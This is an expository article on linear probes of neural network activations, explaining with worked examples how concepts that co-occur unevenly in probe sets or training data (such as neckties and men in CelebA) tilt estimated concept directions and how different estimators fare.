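# Probing neural network activations for concepts that occur together unevenly in training data

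## Activations, probes and concepts that occur together

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's activations to find out whether the network represents a concept and, if so, along which direction. The concept can be almost anything people can label, such as a necktie in a photograph, the tense of a sentence, or a lie in a chatbot's answer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's use on language models and its limits. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) still counts linear probing among the simplest and most widely used ways to extract concepts from such models.

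A probe learns from examples with and without a concept, and examples that share one concept usually share others. Most people who wear neckties in photographs are men. A probe trained on such photographs may measure neckties, men, or a mixture of the two.

### Activations and linear probes

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, a vector called an activation. The network computes one activation per layer for each input or, in a language model, for each token (a word or a piece of a word). In the language model BERT base, each layer's activation has 768 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, call each of these numbers a neuron. A concept direction is the vector by which an activation shifts when the concept is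 present and everything else stays the same.

To train a linear probe, a researcher first assembles a set of labelled examples, called the probe set. This set is distinct from the network's training data, which the researcher often cannot inspect. The network processes each example, and the researcher records the activation *h* at a chosen layer. The probe gives that activation the score *w·h + c*, where the weight vector *w* holds one weight per neuron and *c* is a constant. An optimiser then adjusts *w* and *c*, leaving the network unchanged, until positive examples get high scores and negative examples get low ones.

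The name goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who fitted a classifier of this kind to each of many layers of an image network in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared the probes to thermometers placed at different points. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into object classes, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last layer they list. However, a probe's success does not by itself show that training shaped the activations. On handwritten digits, the random layers of an untrained network were enough to reduce the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

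In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used a linear classifier's weights to represent a concept. They trained the classifier to distinguish a network's activations on pictures that show the concept, such as stripes, from its activations on random pictures. They called the vector orthogonal to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector, or CAV. They could then measure, for example, whether a small step along the stripes CAV raises the network's score for "zebra". They note that related concepts, such as brown and black hair, often give CAVs that are far from orthogonal. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties.

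### What the weight vector means

Sajjad and colleagues describe methods that treat each weight in *w* as an importance score for one neuron. The geometric reading instead treats the whole vector *w* as the direction in which the network encodes the concept. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. For example, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compares the weight vectors of separately trained probes to recover how concepts relate.

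That reading needs some care, because *w* is whatever vector best separates the labels in the probe set. Some of its weights may cancel noise, in which case *w* differs from the direction in which activations move when the concept appears. A difference-in-means probe avoids this problem because its direction is the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it. In *SwordBench*, a benchmark of CAVs for image models, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) found that two more elaborate methods give almost the same direction as difference-in-means when positives and negatives are equal in number, with cosine similarities above 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

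A successful probe does not show that the network uses the concept. As Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) point out in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, the probe is trained separately from the network and may pick up a mere correlation between activation and concept. To test whether the network uses the concept, researchers turn to steering, which means changing activations along a direction and observing what else in the network changes.

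### An additive model of two concepts

A simple model is enough to reason about two overlapping concepts, A and B:

activation = baseline + *a·u* + *b·v* + noise

Here *a* is 1 when concept A is present and 0 otherwise, and *b* does the same for concept B. The vectors *u* and *v* are the directions for A and B. The baseline is the average activation when neither concept is present, and the noise covers everything else about the input. If A is "necktie" and B is "man", the average activation for a man in a necktie is baseline + *u* + *v*. A good necktie probe responds to *u* but not to *v*. Entanglement means that the estimated direction for one concept also responds to the other.

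Real networks partly fit the additive model described above. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) tested it on three families of image models (CLIP, SigLIP and DINO), using images that vary in properties such as shape, colour and position. Within the part of activation space that linear probes read, a sum of one vector per property explained roughly 40 to 60% of the variance, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different properties were also close to perpendicular, with average cosine similarities of about 0.1. The fit looks similar or somewhat worse in text. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) reports that an additive model explains 32% of the variance of concept codes in the smallest GPT-2 and 48% in a one-billion-parameter LLaMA. Some of the unexplained variance is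 harmless, because inputs with identical labels still differ in ways that the additive model already treats as noise.

The rest is interaction. Two yes-or-no concepts produce four average activations, and a fourth vector, added only when both concepts are present, would fit all four exactly:

interaction = mean(both) − mean(A only) − mean(B only) + mean(neither)

The additive model sets this vector to zero, which assumes that a necktie shifts the activation in the same way on a woman as on a man. That kind of assumption is wrong for some tasks. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "January to March is as long as May to", where the correct answer is July. They split its activations into a mean, one additive term for each of the three months, and interaction terms. No sum of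 single-month terms can encode the distance between two months, and removing the January–March interaction from the middle layers sharply reduced accuracy. The additive model is a better approximation for labels that an input either has or lacks, like neckties, than for relations between parts of the input.

### Cells and the co-occurrence gap

Two yes-or-no concepts divide a probe set into four cells, one for each combination of labels. For example, an imaginary set of 1,000 photographs, each of one person, might contain 400 men and 600 women, with 78 of the men and 2 of the women wearing neckties.

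| Invented counts | Man | Woman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necktie | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| No necktie | 322 | 598 | 920 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The two women in neckties form a minority cell, a cell that breaks the usual correlation and therefore has few examples. The co-occurrence gap, δ, puts a number on the imbalance. For a probe of concept A it is

δ = P(B | A) − P(B | not A),

or how much more often B appears when A is present than when A is absent. For the necktie probe, 78 of the 80 positives are men (0.975) and 322 of the 920 negatives are men (0.35), so δ is 0.625. For a probe of "man" the roles swap: 78 of 400 men wear neckties (0.195) and 2 of 600 women do (0.003), which gives a δ of only 0.19.

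Both figures describe the same photographs, but they differ because δ is a shared quantity divided by the variance of the label that the probe is learning. The shared quantity is the excess of men in neckties over what chance would produce, 0.078 − 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.046. The variance of a label with frequency *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.074 for neckties and 0.24 for men. A rare label has little variance, so its δ is large. A larger δ pulls a probe's direction further towards the other concept, so the same overlap affects the rarer concept's probe more.

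The invented counts are close to some real ones. CelebA is a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, and Zaigrajew and colleagues give the counts for its training portion: 162,770 photographs, of which 68,261 have the label "Male" and 11,890 the label "Wearing Necktie". Of the neckties, 99.76% are on men. The gaps work out at about 0.62 for neckties and 0.17 for men. (The "Male" label records how someone classified the face from its appearance. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, caution against reading it as biological sex or as the person's own gender identity.)

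The product of the two gaps is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient. The coefficient here is about 0.33, as Park and He also report for these two labels. The gap for one of the two probes is nearly twice that size, which is easy to miss because a correlation of 0.33 would seem modest to most people.

In one-way overlap, nearly all A are B but few B are A, as with neckties and men. In mutual overlap, each concept nearly implies the other and both gaps are large, as with heavy makeup and lipstick in CelebA, whose correlation is 0.80. In exclusion, the concepts tend not to occur together, so δ is negative, as with lipstick and "Male", whose correlation is −0.79.

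Text has the same patterns. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) reports that in BiasBios, a set of short professional biographies, 85% of surgeons are male and 91% of nurses are female. The gap δ between surgeons and nurses in the share who are male is thus 0.85 − 0.09 = 0.76. Klein also builds probe sets in which the two labels agree on a chosen share ρ of examples. With balanced labels, δ = 2ρ − 1, so his strongest setting, ρ = 0.9, gives a gap of 0.8.

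The pattern of overlap can show up directly in the angle between two CAVs. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained networks on three versions of a synthetic image set of coloured shapes. When colour and shape were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When triangles were the only red shapes, a one-way overlap, the two vectors became slightly similar. When red and triangle only ever occurred together, the vectors were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for a single concept. Exclusion left a mark as well. An object can have only one colour, and the CAVs for different colours often pointed partly away from each other, so that the vector for "red" also carried "not blue" and "not green". (*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) sets label correlations beside CAV similarities in the same way for CelebA.)

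### Balancing labels does not balance cells

Researchers usually give a probe as many negative examples as positive ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues, for example, use 500 of each when enough are available, and for real photographs they draw the negatives at random from images that lack the concept. This balances the examples for concept A but not for concept B.

We can check this with the invented photographs. If we keep all 80 neckties and draw 80 of the other 920 photographs at random, about 28 of those drawn will show men, because 35% of the 920 do. The probe now trains on 78 men among 80 positives and 28 men among 80 negatives. δ is still 0.975 − 0.35 = 0.625, because it compares the share of men within each group and does not depend on the size of the groups. The correlation coefficient gets worse, rising from 0.35 to 0.66, because neckties are no longer rare in the smaller set.

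To close the gap, the researcher has to choose the negatives by concept B as well. Seventy-eight men and two women without neckties would match the positives and bring δ to zero. But the set would still contain only two women in neckties, so the probe's behavior on women in neckties would depend on those two photographs, as would any check on whether the additive model holds for them.

Zaigrajew and colleagues encountered this problem with Waterbirds, an image dataset whose makers replaced the backgrounds of bird photographs with land or water. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. For a probe of the background, the gap with respect to the bird is 0.84. In preliminary experiments with random sampling, the CAVs for the background aligned with features of the bird. The researchers therefore held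 the bird fixed. For "land", they used landbirds on land as positives and landbirds on water as negatives.

Ordinary scores can fail to reveal the confusion. The usual one is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means every positive scores below every negative. On the invented photographs, a "necktie probe" that responds only to whether the person is a man would have an AUROC for neckties of 0.5 + δ/2, or 0.81, counting tied scores as half. Many people would accept that as a decent probe. Worst-group accuracy, a classifier's accuracy on the cell or subclass where it does worst, would reveal the problem. If the probe classified every man as wearing a necktie and every woman as not wearing one, it would be wrong about all 322 men without neckties and both women with them, so its worst-group accuracy would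 be zero.

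## How uneven co-occurrence tilts a probe's direction

A necktie probe that responds only to men is an extreme case. Most probes mix the two concepts, and the mix depends on the co-occurrence gap δ and on how the researcher estimates the direction. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, uses three standard estimators: the difference in means, a version of it that adjusts for the spread of the activations, and logistic regression. On skewed data, all three tilt towards the overlapping concept, but by different amounts.

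### The difference-in-means direction

The tilt of a difference-in-means probe follows from the additive model in two lines. Examples with concept A all contain *u*, and a share P(B | A) of them also contain *v*. Examples without A contain no *u*, but a share P(B | not A) of them contain *v*. If the noise averages out in both groups, then

mean with A = baseline + *u* + P(B | A)·*v*

mean without A = baseline + P(B | not A)·*v*

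and subtracting the second from the first leaves

difference in means = *u* + δ*v*.

The probe therefore contains all of A's direction plus a fraction δ of B's. For the invented photographs, the necktie probe is *u* + 0.625*v*, where *u* is the direction for "necktie" and *v* is the direction for "man". The probe for "man" contains only 0.19 of the necktie direction. The derivation doesn't require *u* and *v* to be perpendicular. If they are not, the necktie probe would respond somewhat to men even if δ were zero.

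If the concepts interact, the estimate has one more term, P(B | A) times the interaction vector. Nearly all the neckties in the photographs are on men, so the "necktie" part of the estimate almost entirely reflects how a necktie shifts the activation when a man wears it. If neckties shift the activation differently on women, the probe has hardly any data to learn that difference from.

### The linear discriminant direction

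The difference in means ignores how widely the examples scatter within each class. The linear discriminant, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, takes this into account. It looks for the weight vector that makes the gap between the two classes' average scores as large as possible relative to the spread of scores within each class. The solution is

*w* = Σ⁻¹ · (difference in means),

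where Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much activations vary in every direction among examples with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse amounts to dividing by variance, so directions in which a class scatters widely get less weight.

In the additive model, that scatter has two sources. The noise contributes a variance σ² in every direction (assuming it is equally strong in all of them). Concept B contributes extra variance along *v*, because some examples in each class have B and others lack it. We can call this extra variance *s*². It is the average over the two classes, weighted by their size, of P(1 − P), where P is the share of the class that has B. If *u* and *v* are perpendicular and have length 1, the discriminant divides the *u* part by σ² and the *v* part by σ² + *s*². After rescaling, the direction is

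*w* ∝ *u* + δ · σ²/(σ² + *s*²) · *v*.

The fraction σ²/(σ² + *s*²) is less than 1 whenever B varies within a class, so the discriminant relies on B less than the difference in means does. The fraction is zero only when there is no noise, and it grows as noise makes A harder to read directly, so the discriminant then relies more on B. With a δ of 0.8 and an *s*² of 0.09, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves 0.08 of *v* in the probe, while noise with a standard deviation of 1 leaves 0.73.

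By the same formula, balancing the labels can tilt the discriminant probe further toward "man". Among the invented photographs, nearly all the positives are men, so almost all the within-class variance of "man" comes from the negatives. With all 1,000 photographs and noise of 0.3, the discriminant probe for neckties contains 0.19 of the "man" direction. If the researcher cuts the negatives from 920 to 80, they have less weight in the average, *s*² falls, and the probe contains 0.26. The difference-in-means probe contains 0.625 in both cases.

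### A worked example

To see how these tilts affect accuracy, suppose a probe set has 1,000 examples, of which 450 have both concepts, 50 have only A, 50 have only B, and 450 have neither. B is present in 90% of the examples with A and 10% of those without A, so δ is 0.8. Suppose also that *u* and *v* are perpendicular with length 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in every direction, and the threshold is midway between the average scores of the two classes.

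The difference-in-means probe points along *u* + 0.8*v*. Leaving out the baseline, which shifts every score equally, the average scores in the four cells are:

- 1.8 with both concepts
- 1.0 with only A
- 0.8 with only B
- 0 with neither

The threshold is at 0.9. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √(1 + 0.8²), or 0.38. Examples with both concepts average 0.9 above the threshold, which is 2.3 standard deviations, so the probe classifies 99% of them correctly. Examples with only A average 0.1 above it, or 0.26 standard deviations, so the probe classifies 60% of them correctly. Examples with neither concept and examples with only B average the same distances below the threshold, so the probe classifies 99% and 60% of them correctly, respectively.

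For the discriminant, the share of B is 0.9 in one class and 0.1 in the other, so *s*² is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The noise variance σ² is also 0.09, so the fraction is one half and the probe points along *u* + 0.4*v*. The same arithmetic gives the other accuracies below. The figure for logistic regression is an approximation for unlimited data with the same proportions.

| Probe | Direction | All examples | Majority cells | Minority cells |
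|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own direction | *u* | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Difference in means | *u* + 0.8*v* | 95.2% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Linear discriminant | *u* + 0.4*v* | 96.9% | 98.5% | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | about *u* + 0.3*v* | 97.0% | 98% | 87% |

The probe along *u* and the difference-in-means probe have the same overall accuracy, with about 48 errors each in 1,000 examples. The minority cells hold only a tenth of the examples, but they contain about 40 of the difference-in-means probe's errors, compared with about 5 for the probe along *u*. On a new set with 250 examples in each cell, the probe along *u* would still be right 95% of the time, the discriminant 90%, and the difference in means 80%.

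### Why better training does not remove the tilt

The probe along *u* is the only one in the table that measures A alone, but two of the others beat it on the data they were made for because B is evidence about A in that data. The odds of A are 9 to 1 when B is present and 1 to 9 when it is absent, so going from B absent to B present raises the natural log of the odds by 2 × ln 9, or 4.4. A full step along *u* raises it by 1/σ², or 11.1. A classifier given B's true value would therefore do best to weight B 4.4/11.1, or about 0.4, times as much as A.

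A probe that ignored B would lose useful information, so any method that rewards accuracy on this probe set will favor probes that make some use of B. Among linear probes with a midway threshold, the most accurate one points along roughly *u* + 0.3*v*. Adding more examples in the same proportions only makes the estimates converge more tightly on the tilted directions. A larger, nonlinear probe would also use B, for the same reason. A held-out test set with the same skew does not expose the problem. Changing the proportions does change the result. For example, giving every cell equal weight brings δ to zero.

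The worked example also favors the difference in means because it gives the two concepts equally strong effects on the activation. Suppose *v* is twice as long as *u*, as it might be if the network represents a person's sex more prominently than a necktie. The difference in means is still *u* + 0.8*v*, but B now raises the score by 3.2 and A by only 1. The probe would then classify just 3% of examples in the minority cells correctly while still scoring 90% overall, so it would in effect be a probe for B. The discriminant is much more accurate in the minority cells, at 72%, because a longer *v* also means more scatter within each class.

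Researchers have found this kind of reliance in trained networks. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compared CAVs from linear classifiers with vectors deliberately trained on features correlated with the concept but not necessary for it. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the ordinary CAVs often had high accuracy while relying heavily on those correlated features.

### Logistic regression and regularisation

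Most linear probes are logistic regressions. A logistic regression turns the probe's score into a probability and fits the weights that make the observed labels as probable as possible. The resulting direction has no general formula, but Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that it matches the discriminant's direction when both classes are bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance. In the worked example, each class is two separate clumps, one with B and one without, so logistic regression gives a slightly different direction, at about 0.3 instead of 0.4.

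Researchers almost always add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation. An activation may have several thousand numbers, while the probe set has only a few hundred or a few thousand examples. The within-class covariance then has no inverse, and many different classifiers can separate the training examples perfectly, though perfect separation does not prevent the tilt. Sadeghi and Becker point out that on such data, as the penalty shrinks towards zero, logistic regression tends towards the direction that leaves the widest margin between the classes, so the discriminant formula no longer describes that direction.

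The usual fix for the discriminant is to add a constant λ to the variance in every direction before inverting. In the additive model this gives

*w* ∝ *u* + δ · (σ² + λ)/(σ² + *s*² + λ) · *v*.

When λ is zero, the probe is the discriminant. As λ grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the probe approaches the difference in means, which includes the full δ*v*. In the worked example, setting λ to the noise variance, 0.09, raises the *v* part from 0.4 to 0.53 and lowers accuracy in the minority cells from 82% to 75%. Overall accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point.

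Logistic regression behaves similarly under a strong penalty on squared weights. The penalty keeps the weights close to zero, so the probe gives every example nearly the same probability and every example has about equal influence on the weights. Their combined influence points along the difference in means. If the labels are balanced, an optimiser that starts from zero also takes its first step in this direction, so stopping training early has much the same effect as a penalty. When concepts overlap, this kind of penalty makes the probe rely more on the other concept.

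Sadeghi and Becker tested the whole range between the two extremes in three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B). They built truthfulness directions from true and false answers to questions, and sentiment directions from positive and negative reviews. Detection worked best when λ was close to the average within-class variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples, compared with only 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Adjusting for covariance therefore helps detection far more in real activations than in the worked example, presumably because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. But the held-out examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the higher scores could partly reflect whatever else co-occurs with truth or positive sentiment in those datasets.

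### Readout weights and patterns

The discriminant's weights can differ greatly from the concept's direction, even though the discriminant detects the concept much better. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why. Neuroimaging researchers used linear classifiers to read mental states from brain recordings, and they often took a large weight on an electrode as a sign that the mental state was active there.

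In the simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as a heartbeat, and a second channel records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal best, so the weights are 1 and −1. The second channel gets as much weight as the first although it contains none of the signal. In another example, the two classes differ by 3 units in the first channel and not at all in the second, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The discriminant weights are then in the ratio 1 to 2, with the larger weight on the second channel, which contains no information about the class. These weights are correct for their purpose because they raise the correlation between score and label from 0.83, for the first channel alone, to 0.92.

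Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of vector. An extraction filter, or readout weight vector, recovers the signal when multiplied with the data. An activation pattern describes how the signal appears in the data. For a single probe, they obtain the pattern by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which gives the covariance between each channel and the probe's score. In the second example, this turns the weights (1, 2) back into the pattern (1, 0).

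They also tested the conversion on simulated 64-channel recordings made up of 10% signal, 60% disturbance and 30% random noise. Across 100 datasets, the patterns correlated with the true one at 0.96 to 0.99, while the raw weights of an unpenalised logistic regression correlated at only 0.44. A penalty on absolute weights raised this to 0.65 and a penalty on squared weights to 0.76, so regularisation helped, but the weights were still not a reliable guide. Moving closer to the difference in means could only help in this simulation because the disturbance was unrelated to the label.

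Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction to CAVs in *Navigating Neural Space*. They predict each neuron's activation from the label, rather than the label from the neurons, and call the resulting vector a Pattern-CAV. For a yes-or-no concept, they prove that this vector is the difference in means. They also show that each entry scales with its neuron's activations, as it should if the vector describes how activations move. If one neuron's values become 1,000 times larger, its entry in the Pattern-CAV also becomes 1,000 times larger, while its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression becomes 1,000 times smaller.

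### Where the pattern fails

Pahde and colleagues also prove that adding noise to a neuron leaves the expected Pattern-CAV unchanged. The proof assumes that the noise is independent of the concept label, so that it has the same average with and without the concept. They also count signals from other concepts as noise. The assumption holds for a concept that occurs equally often in both classes, but for one with a co-occurrence gap, the two averages differ by δ*v*, and that difference is added to the estimate. They leave disentangling correlated concept directions to future research.

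Haufe and colleagues had already acknowledged the same limit for brain recordings. When two brain processes are correlated, the pattern for one usually also highlights channels that belong to the other. They do not regard this as an error, because those channels are statistically related to the process under study. The pattern is correct if we want to know which parts of the activation vary with the label in this dataset, but it is off by δ*v* if we want to estimate the concept direction.

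Converting a better probe into a pattern still gives a direction tilted toward *v*. In the worked example, the discriminant's weights are *u* + 0.4*v*. Multiplying them by the covariance of the activations gives *u* + 0.8*v*, which is the difference in means again. Sadeghi and Becker derive this equivalence for discriminants in general. Even a perfect probe, which points along *u* alone, would convert to a pattern of about *u* + 0.59*v*. Its score ignores B but rises with A, and B tends to come with A in this data.

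### Choosing between the estimators

The choice between weights and patterns therefore depends on the kind of disturbance in the activations. In the second example from Haufe and colleagues, where the disturbance is unrelated to the label, the pattern matches the true direction exactly, while the weights have a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with it. In the worked example, where the disturbance is an overlapping concept and the noise is equal in all directions, the ranking reverses, with cosine similarities to *u* of 0.93 for the discriminant's weights and 0.78 for the difference in means. Real activations contain both kinds of disturbance, so neither estimator is reliable in general.

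The experiments in favour of patterns mostly concern the first kind. Pahde and colleagues tested concepts that they could add to or remove from an image, which gave them the true shift in activation for comparison. The concepts were a timestamp pasted onto photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and a set of body parts in computer-generated birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, the Pattern-CAVs were closer to the true shift than CAVs from a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier. The classifier's CAVs better separated images with the concept from images without it. In the bird images, the parts other than the one defining the class varied at random, so there was little overlap between parts that could affect the Pattern-CAV.

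The choice of CAV can also matter when researchers use the direction to retrain a network. Pahde and colleagues penalised their skin-lesion network for relying on the timestamp. Before this correction, an attribution method traced 62% of the evidence in the image to the timestamp. Correcting with a Pattern-CAV reduced this share to 26%, while the best of four classifier-based CAVs reduced it only to 54%. On two other networks, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, the choice of CAV made little difference to this measure.

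Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) state in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that using the difference in means requires activations to change with the concept along a fixed direction and other factors to be controlled. They found that the method worked better than classifier probes for making a network stop relying on the background in bird photographs. To control other factors, they showed each of 64 birds on both land and water, so the birds were the same in both groups.

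Ordinary photo collections don't contain such pairs. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* fitted Pattern-CAVs on CelebA one concept at a time, and the vectors for beards and neckties still pointed in similar directions. Adding such a "necktie" vector to a face in an image generator can give the person a mustache as well as a necktie.

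## Correlation in the model's training data and in the probe's

A "necktie" vector can also add a mustache for two reasons. The photographs in the probe set may pair neckties with facial hair too often, which tilts the estimate towards *u* + δ*v*. Better-chosen photographs will fix this. But the image generator was also trained on photographs in which neckties and facial hair go together, so it may represent the two along similar directions. A better probe set cannot change that, because it doesn't alter the network.

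### Overlap that a balanced probe set does not remove

Suppose that *u* and *v* have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, so that *u·v* = 0.5, and that the probe set has equally many examples in all four cells. Then δ is zero, and in the additive model the difference-in-means probe recovers *u* exactly. But because *u* and *v* are not perpendicular, an example that contains only B still gets a score of 0.5, half as much as an example that contains only A.

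The direction *u* − 0.5*v* ignores B, because its product with *v* is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Leaving out the baseline, the average scores are:

| Example contains | Score along *u* | Score along *u* − 0.5*v* |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Only A | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Only B | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

With the noise and midway threshold from the earlier worked example, the probe along *u* classifies 99% of examples correctly when both concepts are present or both are absent, but only 80% when just one is present. The probe along *u* − 0.5*v* classifies 93% correctly in all four cases, slightly below the 95% that a probe along *u* reaches when the two directions are perpendicular, because subtracting 0.5*v* also removes some of the signal for A.

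Balancing the cells still helps here because it lets a classifier approximate the better direction. On the balanced set, the linear discriminant is about *u* − 0.37*v*, and it approaches *u* − 0.5*v* as the noise shrinks. The best readout weights therefore differ from the concept direction even on balanced data. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that these weights and the concept direction can be almost perpendicular, unless both have lengths close to 1.

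### Superposition and helpful interference

One reason directions overlap is lack of space. A layer with 768 numbers has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a network may represent many more features than that ("feature" is the usual word in this literature for a concept or any other property that a network represents). When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, some of their directions must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split the score of a linear readout into signal, which comes from the feature itself, and cross-talk, which comes from other features that are present and whose directions overlap the readout. The score of 0.5 for an example with only B is cross-talk.

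Lack of space does not explain why related concepts should overlap more than unrelated ones. Earlier work on superposition mostly assumed that features are rare and uncorrelated. Cross-talk between such features is noise, which a good arrangement keeps small. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that cross-talk between correlated features can help.

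They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the words that occur together in Wikipedia text. Each input is a "bag of words", a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which vocabulary words appear in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The encoder gives every word a direction and adds up the directions of the words present, so the additive model holds by construction. The sum has far fewer than 10,000 numbers, for example 200 or 1,000. To decide whether word *i* was in the text, the decoder computes

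score of word *i* = (*w*ᵢ·*w*ᵢ)·*x*ᵢ + Σ (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)·*x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ

where *x* is 1 for a word that is present and 0 otherwise, the sum runs over all other words *j*, and *b*ᵢ is a constant. It then replaces negative scores with zero, an operation called a ReLU. The sum is the interference from other words.

Interference can help when two words almost always appear together. In an invented example, the autoencoder can give both words the same direction, each with a squared length of 0.5. When both are present, each word gets 0.5 from itself and 0.5 from the other, for the correct score of 1. This takes one dimension instead of the two that perpendicular words would need, and half the total squared weight. But when only one word appears, both score 0.5, and the compressed code doesn't show which word it was.

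Such solutions are more likely when the code is much smaller than the vocabulary (a tight bottleneck) and when training penalizes large weights (weight decay). The researchers argue that an autoencoder that keeps every word separate and filters out interference needs a total squared weight of about the number of words, while one that uses the correlations needs only about the number of dimensions in the code. With 10,000 words and a 200-dimensional code, the totals are about 10,000 and 200.

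Prieto and colleagues first tried this on 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, so that neighbours were correlated. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder placed the features on a circle that matched their correlations. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the negative interference. With 12, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and the circle disappeared. In the Wikipedia experiment, words clustered by meaning when the code had 200 numbers. The clusters weakened at 800 but came back when the researchers added weight decay.

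The months of the year gave the clearest pattern. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and the other months follow the same cycle. The autoencoder's directions for the 12 months also formed a circle in calendar order, even when the code had 1,000 dimensions. The directions for words like "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards those of the months they occur with, so "December" raised the score of "Christmas". No two months had perpendicular directions, yet a separately trained linear decoder explained 98% of the variance in which months were present. A probe can therefore tell concepts apart even when their directions overlap in this way, provided that it subtracts the cross-talk.

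The autoencoder depended more on context for rarer words. It barely detected "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, but it explained over half of the word's variance in real passages, where related words such as the band members' surnames added to the score. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles".

### How far co-occurrence determines the angles

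An autoencoder for word lists is much simpler than a language model, but similar evidence exists for larger models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) mathematically derives the circle of months for word embeddings, which are vectors that a simple model learns only from how often pairs of words occur together. The predicted shape also matched the activations of large language models.

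They then deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics and fitted the embeddings again. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August, which is enough to place the months relative to each other. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to produce the circle, but adding number words was not. So two concepts may overlap in a network because of what each occurs with, even if they never occur together. Removing every photograph of a man in a necktie from a network's training data would therefore not guarantee that the directions for "man" and "necktie" were perpendicular.

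Other studies find a weaker or opposite effect of correlation. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that in small models, features correlated in pairs had directions perpendicular to their partners', apparently because features that are often active together interfere most. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examined the image model DINO and found that concepts that are often active together have only slightly closer directions. The study took these directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that itself makes errors when concepts are correlated. In *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), networks trained on the synthetic command language SCAN represented the same concepts at different angles depending on the network's width and how much of the data it was trained on.

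These results need not conflict. Shi and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the training objective and the full distribution of features, and Prieto and colleagues found different arrangements within one setup by changing only the size of the code. They also found overlap without correlation. They trained a network to give the compass direction from one city to another, and its representations of the cities were arranged like a map because coordinates are useful for the task, even though no pair of cities appeared more than once. The correlation between two labels in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to the angle between their directions, so researchers have to measure the angle in the network itself.

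### When the network does not learn both concepts

In the extreme form of the second cause, the network never learned to tell the concepts apart. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher studied this in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), using concept models, which are networks trained to output named concepts that a second model can use to make a final decision. They generated images containing two to four objects, drawn from six shapes. They trained the models on images in which two of the shapes were correlated and tested them on images in which none were.

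For the first pair, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles), accuracy on the torus stayed high at every correlation. Accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations when there was less training data. At a correlation of 1, the models scored 99.5% on the torus and 43% on the icosphere. An "icosphere" output that had become a second torus detector would score about the same, 44%, if each test image contained two to four different shapes picked at random, because torus and icosphere would both be present or both be absent in about 44% of images. For cube and sphere, accuracy fell on both shapes when they were perfectly correlated, to 66% and 78%.

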